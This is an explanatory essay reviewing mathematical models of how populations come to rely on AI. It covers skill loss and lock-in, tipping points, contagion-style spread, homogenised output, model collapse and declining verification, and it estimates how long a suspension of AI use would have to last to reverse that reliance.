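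An employer cannot detect the trap from output, because output rises at first whether or not the worker will end up worse off. Caosun and Aral recommend testing people regularly without AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument from one worker to a firm's successive cohorts of staff. In its model, the firm saves on wages whether or not its junior staff are still learning, so its accounts look equally good either way. Nor would any one employee's work reveal that a whole cohort had stopped learning.

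## When a whole population tips into reliance

People deciding whether to use AI usually know how it has worked out for others, and they may copy a colleague who does well with it. They may also gain little from it if everyone else hands in similar work. The model by Frigerio and colleagues includes both effects. It also tracks each person's skill, whereas people in Krakauer's population game either keep a skill or outsource the task.

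### What people earn and whom they copy

Everyone in the model does the same kind of task, with AI or without it. On a scale where a fully skilled person working without AI earns 1, their earnings are

without AI: s

with AI: b − c · x

Here, s is the person's unaided skill, b is the benefit of AI and x is adoption. The crowding cost c is the value that AI-assisted work loses when everybody uses AI, since AI tends to make people's work more alike and people value originality. If b is 0.6 and c is 0.25, the first AI user earns 0.6, but each user earns only 0.35 once everybody uses AI.

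In this model, experts and beginners earn the same when they use AI. That is doubtful for work like programming, where an expert can catch mistakes that a beginner would miss.

When people reconsider how they work and compare themselves with a peer who works the other way, they copy the peer with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β · D))

where D is how much more the peer earns. In the main simulations β is 0.5, so the probability is 50% when both earn the same and 54% when the peer earns 0.3 more. Copying is therefore close to random, with a slight bias towards success. People also switch now and then for reasons unrelated to earnings, at a rate m.

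Skill then follows behaviour:

without AI: s' = ε(1 − s)

with AI: s' = ε(η − s)

Practice moves skill towards 1, and AI use moves it towards η, the skill a permanent AI user retains. Both changes happen at speed ε. Most of the published examples set η to 0, so a permanent user eventually loses all skill. This probably exaggerates the loss, because people who read and correct AI output still get some practice.

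### The condition for two stable outcomes

Frigerio and colleagues start with a simplified version in which everyone who works without AI has the average skill of the whole population. If s now stands for that average, adoption changes at the rate

x' = x(1 − x)(b − c · x − s) + m(1 − 2x)

The first part describes copying, which favours whichever way of working earns more. The last part describes random switching, which pulls adoption towards one half because more people leave the larger group by chance than leave the smaller one.

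If adoption stays at x for long enough, average skill settles at 1 − (1 − η)x. The advantage of using AI is then

b − 1 + (1 − η − c)x

This has the same form as a + g · e in the earlier illustration. The intrinsic advantage a is b − 1, AI's benefit minus what an expert earns without it. The feedback strength g is 1 − η − c, where 1 − η is the skill that permanent AI use destroys and c is the crowding cost. The "adapted environment" is a population out of practice.

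Without random switching, any positive g allows two stable outcomes at some level of benefit. Random switching makes the condition stricter. Setting x' to zero gives the benefit at which adoption could remain at x:

b = 1 − g · x + m(2x − 1) / (x(1 − x))

If b rises with x all the way along this curve, each level of benefit goes with a single level of adoption. If the curve falls in the middle, some levels of benefit go with three levels of adoption. The lowest and highest are stable, and the middle one divides the populations that move down from those that move up. The slope of the curve is

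−g + m(1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²)

The expression in brackets is smallest when x is one half, where it equals 4 + 4 = 8. So the curve falls somewhere only if

g > 8m

In words, the loss of skill has to outweigh crowding by more than eight times the rate of random switching.

In the main example, η is 0, c is 0.25 and m is 0.002. This makes g 0.75 and 8m only 0.016, so the condition is easily met. If AI's benefit slowly rises from a low level, adoption gradually increases to about 5%, then jumps to over 99% when the benefit reaches 0.925. If the benefit later declines, nearly everybody keeps using AI until the benefit falls to 0.325. Average skill collapses at the upper tipping point and recovers only at the lower one.

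At a benefit of 0.6, low and high adoption are both stable, and the dividing line between them is at about 53% adoption if skills have had time to adjust. Experts in the low-adoption population earn 1, while AI users in the high-adoption population earn about 0.35. The AI users would all be better off if everyone went back to practising, but anyone who stops using AI has almost no skill to sell at first.

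Two stable outcomes are possible only when b is below 1, so this kind of lock-in affects tasks that experts still do better without AI. Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons in which AI scored higher than people on closed, structured tasks and lower on open-ended ones. As AI improves, more tasks pass the upper tipping point, and high adoption becomes the only stable outcome for them.

Widespread use can still leave people worse off there. At a benefit of 1.1, the first user gains 0.1 by adopting AI, but once everybody adopts it, each person earns 0.85, less than the 1 they started with. This isn't lock-in, because AI's intrinsic advantage is positive.

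The result is sensitive to random switching. In the main example, only one reconsideration in 2,000 leads to a random switch. If one in 44 did, g would no longer exceed 8m and there would be a single stable outcome. People probably try AI, or drop it, for incidental reasons more often than that. But random switching has so much influence here because people barely favour successful peers. If they favoured them more strongly, both outcomes would remain stable with more random switching.

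With the same crowding and random switching, the population cannot have two stable outcomes if permanent AI users keep at least 73% of full skill.

The condition also assumes that each additional user adds the same amount of crowding. Frigerio and colleagues also try letting crowding grow with the square of adoption, so that it is slight when few people use AI. With c at 1 and η at 0, skill loss and crowding are equally strong at full adoption, so g is 0 and the condition fails. Yet at a benefit of 0.85 there are still two stable outcomes, one with almost no AI use and one with about 80% adoption, so a population can jump suddenly to heavy use even when crowding prevents full adoption.

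### Why personal skill weakens the lock-in

The simplified version assumes that everyone shares a single skill level. In practice, the people who currently work without AI have been practising. Suppose half the population uses AI and average skill is 0.5. If skills adjust about as fast as people switch, average skill is 0.75 among those working without AI and 0.25 among AI users. An AI user who looks at a colleague working without AI therefore sees someone earning 0.75 on average, rather than the 0.5 that the simplified version assumes.

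Let ρ be the speed at which skills adjust divided by the speed at which people switch. The gap in skill between the two groups is (1 − η)ρ / (1 + ρ), and the feedback strength becomes

g = (1 − η) / (1 + ρ) − c

When ρ is 1, the main example has a feedback strength of 0.25, a third of its earlier value. The tipping points move to about 0.79 and 0.96, so the range of benefits with two stable outcomes shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17. The simulations of individual people agree well with these figures. The weaker feedback is also easier to cancel. Fewer than one random switch per hundred reconsiderations would cancel it.

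Most of the change is at the lower tipping point. In both versions, nearly everyone is skilled when few people use AI, so early users have to compete with experts. The versions differ when nearly everyone uses AI. In the simplified version, people who stop using it have no skill, so AI users have no reason to copy them as long as AI-assisted work earns anything.

Lambiotte explains the difference by following one "holdout", a person who stops using AI while everyone else keeps using it. The holdout starts with almost no skill and improves with practice, but may win over others or give up along the way. Holdouts spread if their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds what AI users earn. When ρ is 1 and people copy almost at random, that average is 0.5. With a crowding cost of 0.25, AI users earn less than 0.5 once AI's benefit falls below 0.75. Random switching adds a few extra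 holdouts, which raises the tipping point from 0.75 to 0.79.

If people switch very often, someone who stops using AI goes back to it before regaining much skill, so nobody has a skilled colleague to copy. Lock-in is then nearly as strong as in the simplified version.

Frigerio and colleagues suggest estimating ρ as about 0.7 times how long a person's choice persists, divided by the half-life of an unused skill. For a skill with a half-life of 50 days, ρ is about 0.014 if people choose again every day and about 1 if their choices persist for ten weeks. The main example has only one stable outcome when ρ is above 2.76, which for this skill means choices that persist for more than about six and a half months. However, half-lives measure forgetting, and Lambiotte finds that the lower tipping point depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn faster than they forget, the range with two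 stable outcomes is narrower than this estimate suggests.

Lost skill is a weaker source of lock-in than a shared environment with the same effect on earnings, because people can rebuild their own skill by practising.

### How skills polarise

When people stick with their choices for longer, lock-in weakens but the population splits into more and less skilled groups. Suppose 40% of people use AI at any time, anyone who always uses AI eventually loses all their skill, and average skill is 0.6. If people switch often, almost everyone has recently used AI about 40% of the time, so their skill is near 0.6. If they seldom switch, most AI users have been out of practice for a long time and most others have been practising for a long time, so few people are near the average, though it is still 0.6.

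Frigerio and colleagues approximate the spread of skills with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (1 − x)/ρ and x/ρ. At 40% adoption it gives these shares of the population:

| ρ | Skill below 0.1 | Skill from 0.1 to 0.9 | Skill above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Almost none | Almost all | Almost none |
| 0.3 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 46% |

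The simulations fit these curves closely, though when ρ is 0.3, somewhat more people are highly skilled than the curves predict. Skilled people earn more without AI, so they adopt it more slowly than the formula assumes.

An employer could not tell these populations apart by average test score alone, but they would cope differently with an outage. When ρ is 0.03, everybody would do a mediocre job. When ρ is 3, nearly half could do excellent work and a quarter could do almost nothing. The divided population may be better for a hospital that can send difficult cases to its best doctors, and it keeps more experts who can teach. It is worse for people who have lost the skill and need a job that requires it.

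Weaker lock-in does not always produce a visible split, which requires both groups to be fairly large. The populations in the table have a crowding cost of 1.2, which stops AI from taking over and keeps adoption at 40%. With the earlier crowding cost of 0.25 and ρ at 3, adoption lies between 10% and 90% only if AI's benefit is between about 0.98 and 1.02. Outside that range, nearly everybody works the same way. Polarisation is therefore most likely in work where originality matters a lot, such as advertising or fiction.

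The model also makes a prediction that researchers could test without knowing ρ. Once a population has settled, the average skill gap between people working without AI and AI users should equal

variance of skill / ((1 − η) · x(1 − x))

For example, if 40% of an office uses AI, permanent users lose all their skill, and the variance of unaided skill is 0.12, the gap should be 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5. To check this, an employer would need records of who uses AI and a test that everyone takes without it. But the model assumes everyone has the same potential. Differences in talent or training would add to the variance, so a mismatch wouldn't necessarily disprove the account of skill loss.

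### When AI output becomes more varied

In this model, more varied AI output makes high adoption harder to reverse. It also seems like an obvious improvement, because people often complain that AI makes everyone's work sound the same.

Suppose there are ten kinds of advertisement, and people working without AI produce all ten equally often. Any two people then produce the same kind 10% of the time. If they use an AI that favours certain kinds, they might match 22.5% of the time. Frigerio and colleagues set the crowding cost c to the increase in the probability of a match, here 0.125, multiplied by the loss from a match. If that loss is 2, c is 0.25, as in the main example. If a more varied AI reduces matches to 15%, c falls to 0.10.

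| Matches between AI users | Crowding cost | Adoption jumps up at | Adoption falls back at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 15% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

These figures are for ρ = 1. Variety hardly affects the jump up, because an early AI user mostly competes with people who don't use AI. When nearly everyone uses AI, users mostly compete with each other, so fewer of their matches are worth a lot. AI's own benefit can then fall much further before people stop using it.

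High adoption lasts longer with the varied AI because that AI is better for its users, although they still earn less than experts would. People stop using the repetitive AI and the varied AI at almost the same level of earnings. Just before adoption falls back, a user earns about 0.54 with the repetitive AI (0.79 − 0.25) and 0.55 with the varied one (0.65 − 0.10).

More varied AI output also raises the share of their full skill that users would have to retain to rule out two stable outcomes, from 47% to 77%. An AI company that made its output more varied would therefore need to do more to preserve its users' skills to avoid lock-in. Frigerio and colleagues do not recommend keeping AI output repetitive, and they note that changing its variety could also change AI's benefit, which the calculation holds fixed.

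The result depends on people's output initially being more varied than AI's. In the general version of the model, crowding depends on how different AI's output is from people's, so an AI that shared all their habits would create no extra crowding. Suppose there are two kinds of headline and people write one of them 80% of the time. An AI that wrote both kinds equally often would help early users stand out, so adoption would take off at a lower benefit than with an AI that copied people's habits. The lower tipping point would be the same with either AI, because once everybody used AI, a headline written without it would match the others as often as one written with it.

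### AI use as an epidemic

In *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), Ricard Solé, Michael Levin and colleagues compare the spread of language models to an infection. Their model divides people into uncoupled, coupled and persistently dependent. Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026) describes uncoupled people as not using AI regularly, coupled people as regular users who can still reverse the habit, and persistently dependent people as those whose use has displaced the underlying skill. In the model, people pick up AI use from others and can recover from it, but it spreads more easily as more people adopt it. Beyond a critical threshold, a small increase in adoption can rapidly make a population dependent and cause an abrupt loss of competence.

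Transmission and recovery are not enough for lock-in by themselves. A simpler example with only users and non-users shows why. Let k be the rate at which each user wins over others when hardly anyone uses AI, and q the rate at which users quit:

x' = k · x(1 − x) − q · x

If k is 0.3 per month and q is 0.1, adoption settles at 67%. If k falls to 0.08, AI use dies out, but if k returns to 0.3 while a few users remain, adoption climbs back to 67%. Each pair of rates has one stable outcome, so past levels of adoption don't affect where it settles.

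Suppose each user becomes more persuasive as adoption grows, so that k becomes k(1 + 3x). With k at 0.08 and q at 0.1, adoption dies out if it starts below 17% and settles at 50% if it starts above that. This reinforcement alone creates the lock-in, in which a few users can start an epidemic only if k exceeds 0.1, but an established epidemic lasts until k falls below 0.075.

*Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) uses a similar feedback to represent visibility, perceived legitimacy, collective pressure and the usefulness of having what others have. These would need very different remedies. A company could relieve collective pressure by telling staff that AI is optional, but that would not help much if its customers only accepted documents in a format that needed AI.

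Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* gives a fuller example, a population whose members may turn to AI for advice and emotional support. Each person is a non-user, a casual user or a dependent user. The environment is "relational capital", the amount of trusted and satisfying human support available, on a scale from 0 to 1. AI use erodes this support, and when it is weak, people take up AI faster and dependent users find it harder to stop.

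With Wang's illustrative values, a casual user remains casual for about 2.1 time units and has a 69% chance of becoming dependent. If human support is at its best, dependence lasts another 2 units. A typical new user therefore spends about 3.4 units using AI and wins over 0.25 people per unit, or 0.85 people in total. Because each user wins over fewer than one person, a small group of users shrinks until none remain. If human support has collapsed, dependence lasts 20 units and users are more persuasive, so each new user wins over about 13 people.

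The population therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, nobody uses AI for support. In the other, 26% are casual users, 48% are dependent, and human support has fallen to 0.29. The tipping point between them has about 12% casual users and 9% dependent users, with human support at 0.83. AI use would die out after a small trial, but a sudden rollout to a large part of the population could push the population into the second outcome.

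In this example, the high-reliance outcome is already possible when each new user wins over only 0.69 people. The epidemic models are most useful for showing that widespread dependence can last even when small groups of users fade away. They also draw attention to how long people stay dependent, which can matter as much as how many people start.

Contact between groups also affects whether reliance spreads. Wang links two communities, each made up of 15 groups such as classrooms or workplaces. Without contact between groups, each user draws in an average of 0.85 others, and a small outbreak dies out. With modest exposure to other groups, the average rises to 1.13 and the same outbreak spreads. An employer who studied a single team might therefore miss the risk.

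None of these numbers come from data. Wang cites a four-week randomised study in which people who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Envisioning likewise describes the transitions between Solé and colleagues' three states as illustrative.

AI use may also spread differently from a virus. One contact can be enough to catch an infection, but people may want to see several colleagues succeed with AI before they change how they work. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews this distinction between simple and complex contagion. Experiments have found that behaviours needing reinforcement spread further in clustered networks, where a person's contacts know each other, than in random ones. So cutting links between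 distant groups, which can work against a disease, might do little about a habit that spreads within close teams.

Much AI use does not depend on contact with existing users. The software company whose code reviews He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output with AI. Software makers can also add AI to programs people already use. In a pure epidemic model, a population with no users never gains any, and adoption rises only as fast as users can win over others. An employer can raise adoption in a week, or lower it just as fast by cancelling a licence.

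Dividing people into three states also hides differences within each state. If everyone in a state has the same chance of leaving it, someone who became dependent on AI yesterday recovers as easily as someone who has been dependent for five years. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the newly dependent person still has most of their skill and would earn far more than the long-dependent person on returning to work without AI. For a skill that fades over months, that difference could determine whether a company can reverse its decision to use AI.

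Evidence that AI use spreads socially, or even that a population tips into it suddenly, would not show that it does harm. A virus spreads whether or not it benefits its host, but people often copy a practice because it works. A good recipe spreads this way, and some households come to rely on it.

Solé and colleagues call their remedy "cognitive immunization", which means reducing transmission and making AI use easier to reverse. Envisioning gives the example of preserving opportunities to practise without AI. The medical term suggests a more durable effect, since a vaccine can protect a person for years after a single dose, whereas unaided skill fades unless people keep using it.

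## How widespread AI use can undermine itself

In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, each additional user makes everyone's AI-assisted work less valuable, so crowding works against AI use. Biologists call this kind of process negative niche construction, in which organisms change their environment so that it suits them less well. Its main forms are using up resources and releasing waste, according to Kylafis and Loreau's *Niche construction in the light of niche theory* (2011).

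The bacterium *Pseudomonas veronii* is an extreme case. It grows best in acidic surroundings but makes them more alkaline. Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, found that its populations changed their growth medium so much that they died out. The bacteria survived when the medium contained more buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity, so they had been killed by their own activity, not by the conditions they started in. A single cell that stopped making the medium alkaline would presumably have died with the rest, since they all shared the same medium.

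According to a 2005 model that the University of St Andrews describes, widespread antibiotic use favours resistant bacteria, and resistance can then lead people to avoid antibiotics because taking them is less worthwhile.

In the antibiotics model, people use less of something as its returns fall. The bacteria example is closer to a trap, in which each individual still gains from a practice, or at least loses nothing by it, while the total result declines. Damage from AI use slows the spread of AI only if it hurts users more than non-users.

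### A trap for two people

Suppose Ana and Ben each draft half of a report with AI and share its value equally. A half is worth 8 if its author has checked it and 4 otherwise. Checking takes effort, which subtracts 3 from the author's payoff. The table lists Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben checks | Ben does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Ana checks | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Ana does not check | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Ana gains 1 by not checking, whatever Ben does. She saves 3 in effort and loses only 2, because Ben bears the other half of the lost value. Ben is in the same position, so neither checks and each gets 4, although each would get 5 if both checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

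The trap depends on teammates sharing the losses from each other's mistakes. If Ana wrote the whole report alone, she would bear the full loss from her mistakes, so she would check it. In a team of ten who shared everything equally, her share of the loss from not checking her part would be only 0.4.

Some people would keep checking if mistakes in one half of a report made mistakes in the other half worse. Suppose a report with two unchecked halves is worth only 5 in total, or 2.5 to each author. If Ben doesn't check, Ana now gets 3 by checking and only 2.5 by not checking. In a large population that pairs up at random, the share of people who don't check settles at two-thirds, where those who check and those who don't both get about 3.7 on average. Everybody is still worse off than if they all checked. They are even worse off than in the original trap, because the mistakes do more damage.

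### When everyone's work looks alike

An experiment with GPT-4 provided early evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask the AI for one story idea, and some for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

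Stories by people who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Less creative writers gained the most, and the most creative writers hardly gained at all. But stories in both AI groups were more similar to the average story in their group. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories.

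Doshi and Hauser say this "resembles a social dilemma", but they did not measure any loss to readers. Raters read only six stories each and found those by writers with access to AI more enjoyable. Someone who reads hundreds of stories might mind the sameness more.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) studied the effects of rising AI adoption. When everybody used the same AI agent, individual work improved and took less effort, but work across the population became less varied. More varied agents and closer interaction between person and AI helped preserve that variety. The paper also cites evidence that people's work stays more alike after they lose access to AI.

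If sameness makes work less valuable, it should discourage AI use. Azad and Baten (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*. They compared text written entirely by three AI models with text by unaided people. The tasks were short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. In all nine combinations of model and task, the AI outputs were more alike than the human ones.

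Let Δ be how much more alike two AI outputs are than two human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If k other people use the same model, a user loses

γ(1 − e^(−kΔ))

where γ is the value of being distinctive. A person gains from AI only if its other benefits are greater than this loss. The values of Δ ran from about 0.13 to 0.33. With one other user, the loss is therefore 12% to 28% of γ, and with ten others it is 73% to 96%.

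This effect looks strong enough to limit AI use sharply. If AI's other benefits were worth half of γ, using it would stop being worthwhile once about two to five other people did the same. Far more people than that write with AI, so either distinctiveness matters little in most writing or the formula overstates the loss. The formula treats Δ as the chance that another user's work makes one's own redundant, but two slogans can be similar in meaning without being interchangeable.

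For the everyday objects, Azad and Baten also counted how often two answers gave the same use. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers matched at most about 6 percentage points more often than people's did, so the loss from ten other users would be at most about 46% of γ. The comparison doesn't account for people editing what AI gives them.

The loss cannot exceed γ, so nothing slows adoption if AI's other benefits are worth more than γ. If they are worth less, adoption stops when AI users are no better off than non-users. Nobody ends up worse off than before AI, because non-users' work keeps its full value in this model.

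Developers can weaken this brake on AI use by making AI output more varied. Azad and Baten told the models to answer as people with different combinations of personality traits, and the output became more varied in eight of the nine cases. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ fell from 0.33 to 0.03, which reduces the loss with ten other users from 96% of γ to about 26%.

Sameness becomes a trap if variety benefits people other than the writer. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that by reducing variety, reliance on AI can slow the process in which each generation improves on what the last one knew. It builds on a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most people fall short, but a few do better, often by accident. In each generation, average skill changes by

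−α + β(0.58 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary and N is the number of people.

With 1,000 people, α at 7 and β at 1, average skill rises by about 0.49 per generation. If β falls by 10%, skill declines by 0.26 per generation. AI might also help people copy more accurately. If it lowered α to 6.5 while β stayed 10% lower, skill would rise, but only about half as fast as in the first case. Each person would have a good reason to use AI, since a typical copy would be better, and the slower progress would mostly affect later generations. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such an effect from AI.

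*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) accepts that AI ideas appeal to the average writer even if they reduce the variety that groups need, so it looks for a remedy in how groups work together. Research on problem solving suggests limiting contact between subgroups so that they don't all settle on the same idea too early.

### Training on AI output

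AI output can also spoil the data that later models learn from. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 texts, one of which is about a rare bird. It then writes 1,000 texts for the next model, each with a 0.1% chance of being about that bird. There is a 37% chance that none of them will be, in which case the next model will learn nothing about it. Over many generations, rare subjects disappear. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse.

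In July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a small language model deteriorated as they repeatedly retrained it on its own output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. When they kept a tenth of the original data, the damage was minor.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse comes from throwing the old data away. When they added AI text to the original data instead of replacing it, errors stopped growing. But in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of AI-generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

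AI models have improved greatly since then, even though AI-written text is now common in news articles, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Developers can keep old data and filter new data, so the experiments that discarded all the old data are a poor guide to what will happen. A milder decline could still occur, particularly in subjects where good and bad text are hard to tell apart.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it and examines how this affects everyone's welfare. In the model, people work in pairs and share the value of the result, as Ana and Ben do. Each person does their part by hand, gives it to AI or does nothing, and people copy those who do well. A part done by hand is worth b and costs the worker c_h. Using AI lowers the cost to c_a, but the part is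 then worth b − m · x, where x is adoption and m is the severity of model collapse.

An AI user saves c_h − c_a and loses half of m · x, because the partner bears the other half. AI use therefore spreads until m · x / 2 equals the saving, or until everybody uses AI. In one of the paper's examples, b is 4.5, c_h is 2 and c_a is 1.5. Without AI, everybody works by hand and gets 2.5. The paper's formulas then give these results:

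| Severity of collapse, m | Adoption | Change in each person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +0.50 |
| 0.4 | 100% | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | 100% | −0.30 |
| 1 | 100% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.13 |

When m is 0.8, the population is trapped in a state where everybody uses AI and is worse off. When m is 2, some people go back to working by hand, but too late to prevent a loss. The loss is greatest when m is 1, the highest value at which everybody still uses AI. Above 1, more severe collapse does less harm because it drives more people back to working by hand.

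Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare if people would have done a task even without AI and end up doing it partly by hand and partly with AI. Adoption stops when an AI user's own share of the lost quality equals the effort saved. At that point, the user gains nothing from AI, while the partner loses the same amount of quality and saves no effort. The proof does not assume that quality falls linearly.

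This result depends as much on workers sharing the value of their work as on model collapse. If workers kept the whole value of their own part, adoption would stop when the lost quality equalled the saving, and everybody would be exactly as well off as without AI. The same thing happens in Azad and Baten's model when the brake works.

Some AI use would be beneficial even with severe collapse. When m is 2, payoffs are highest if one person in eight uses AI, a quarter of the level the population reaches. But the gain over having no AI is only about 0.03 per person. AI use works out much better for tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings. In the model, it always produces a gain on these tasks because there is no human work to displace.

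Baumann and colleagues conclude that a lasting mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm. This follows in their model because everyone in it is identical. In reality, some people may work by hand because they are better at it or enjoy it. The result also requires AI's quality to fall well below that of human work, and the paper does not estimate m for any real task. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI recovers as soon as people use it less, but AI-written text would remain in the archives.

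Habit might also spread AI use from tasks where it helps to tasks where it does harm. In the paper's example, people have to work the same way on routine and creative tasks. If they spend 56% of their time on routine tasks, AI lowers their average payoff from 1.55 to 0.80. Most of this loss comes from assuming that people without AI would do the routine tasks by hand, also out of habit. If they could skip those tasks, their average payoff without AI would be only about 0.88, and the loss from AI would shrink to about 0.08.

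### When people stop checking

Mistakes slow AI use only if somebody notices them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five ways of using AI, from reconstructing its reasoning before accepting a conclusion to accepting its output by default. People move between them depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much work it is to check. Those who mainly want to produce a lot tend to stop checking. They then find few errors, so they have little reason to start checking again. If 10% of an AI's answers are wrong and a user notices one in five of the mistakes, the AI seems to be wrong only 2% of the time.

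Across a population, Hila sees a prisoner's dilemma like Ana and Ben's. Careful users are at a disadvantage once most people delegate, because the others produce so much more, and this pulls careful users into delegating too. Hila represents the process by changing Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which each earlier adopter makes a technology more valuable. The value of delegating when n people do it becomes

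U(n) = P(n) / C + r · n

Here P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take and r is the gain from each other person who works the same way. Unlike in Arthur's model, quality depends on how many people delegate. Hila suggests that quality may rise at first but falls once the number of people delegating, n, passes a threshold, n†, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. Under the simpler formal condition that goes with the equation, quality falls from the first user onwards. Hila does not estimate n†, so we cannot tell from the paper whether any profession has passed it.

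Passing n† does not necessarily slow adoption, because each new user still makes delegating more attractive as long as r is greater than the resulting fall in P/C. This can create a trap. Suppose n is a share of the population, and P falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 as n rises from 0 to 1. If delegating takes 0.5 units of effort, P/C falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Careful checking gives a quality of 0.9 for 1 unit of effort. Either way of working is worth another 0.3 if everybody else works that way too.

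When everybody checks, each person gets 1.2, but the first person to delegate gets 1.6, so delegation spreads until everybody delegates. Each person then gets 1.1, which is less than before, but anyone who goes back to checking gets 0.9. If there were no gain from working the same way as others, delegation would stop at about 88% of the population, and everybody would get 0.9, the same as if they all checked.

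Delegation may not take over completely if some people value accuracy or understanding for its own sake. Hila expects that enough of them could keep a mix of people who delegate and people who don't. Delegation could also become unstable if undetected errors accumulated and nobody could tell good work from bad.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, less human review did not lead developers to reverse a larger share of code changes. But developers reverse a change only when they notice something wrong with it, so the share of reversed changes would not reflect any errors nobody found.

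## What the models say about escape

When everyone delegates to AI without checking, each person may be worse off than if everyone checked, but may still lose by being the only one to start checking again. Escaping this situation requires different conditions, or a change in behaviour that is big enough and lasts long enough to change the environment. The two equations from the earlier illustration show how big the change must be and how long it must last.

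In that model, people gain a + g · e by using AI, where a is AI's intrinsic advantage and g · e is what the environment's adaptation, e, adds to it. With a = −0.2 and g = 0.5, full adoption is locked in, because users gain 0.3 once the environment has fully adapted (e = 1).

### Changing the conditions

One way to escape is for the price to rise enough to push a below the lower tipping point of −0.5. The price can fall again once adoption and adaptation have both dropped below 0.4, because AI use will then die out even if a returns to −0.2. Frigerio and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a temporary rise in AI's benefit permanently moves a population to high adoption. A long enough free trial could presumably do the same.

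Weakening the feedback can also end full adoption. When a is −0.2, this happens once g falls below 0.2. A town hall could lower g by continuing to answer the phone, and an employer could lower it by using screening software that doesn't favour AI-written applications. But neither step would reduce AI use for long where a is positive.

Both tipping points describe large populations. In small ones, according to Frigerio and colleagues, chance can push adoption across the dividing line before conditions reach either tipping point. A team of ten might therefore drift into or out of heavy AI use under conditions that would keep a large company at about its current level of use.

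### How long a suspension has to last

Suppose everybody stops using AI at once and the conditions stay the same. The environment then readjusts, and after t years e has fallen from 1 to e^(−t/T), where T is the adjustment time. Nobody gains by resuming once e is below 0.4, which takes

T · ln(g / −a) = T · ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.92 · T

If T is one year, a suspension of 11 months is enough. If T is ten years, it takes 9.2 years.

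How long a suspension must last depends heavily on how good AI is. With T at ten years, a one-year suspension would be enough if a is −0.45, but it would have to last 23 years if a is −0.05. If a is positive, no suspension is long enough.

The length of suspension needed also depends on how many people resume on the day it ends. After 9.2 years no single person gains by resuming, but if many people resumed anyway, the environment would adapt to AI again. With T at ten years, if half the population resumed, the suspension would have to last about 13 years. If more than about 68% did, even an environment with no trace of AI left would readapt before they gave up. If fewer than about 9% did, a one-day suspension would be enough for AI use to die out eventually, because the environment would readjust faster than the remaining users could win others over. A shorter ban that changes people's habits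 is therefore much more useful than a longer one that they obey while waiting for it to lapse.

All of this assumes that the environment returns to how it was. If it never readjusts, e stays at 1, and users gain 0.3 on the day the suspension ends, however long it lasted. If 30% of the adaptation is permanent and T is ten years, e takes 19 years to reach 0.4. If 40% or more is permanent, e never falls below 0.4 and no temporary suspension works.

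Waiting is the only remedy that a permanent change rules out. The price of AI could still rise, or somebody could pay to rebuild what was lost, for instance by reopening a closed department.

### Three rules for relearning a skill

When lost skill is what keeps people using AI, the suspension has to last until they have relearned enough. How long that takes depends on an assumption that each model makes about relearning. For somebody who has stopped using AI altogether, unaided skill s changes at these rates, where k is the speed of learning:

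constant rate, in the model by Frigerio and colleagues: k(1 − s)

ceiling, in the model by Krakauer: k(τ − s)

proportional to remaining skill, in the model by Park and colleagues: k(s + ε)(1 − s)

Here τ is the tool's transparency and ε is a small allowance for learning from no skill. If τ is 1, the three rules give nearly the same results for someone close to full skill, but different results for someone who has lost almost all their skill. The table shows results for a person who starts with no skill and works entirely without AI, with k at 0.05 per week.

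| Rule | Half of full skill | 90% of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 14 weeks | 46 weeks |
| Ceiling of 0.93, as for a map | 15 weeks | 69 weeks |
| Ceiling of 0.25, as for satellite navigation | Never | Never |
| Proportional, ε = 0.25 | 29 weeks | 61 weeks |
| Proportional, ε = 0.01 | 92 weeks | 135 weeks |
| Proportional, ε = 0 | Never | Never |

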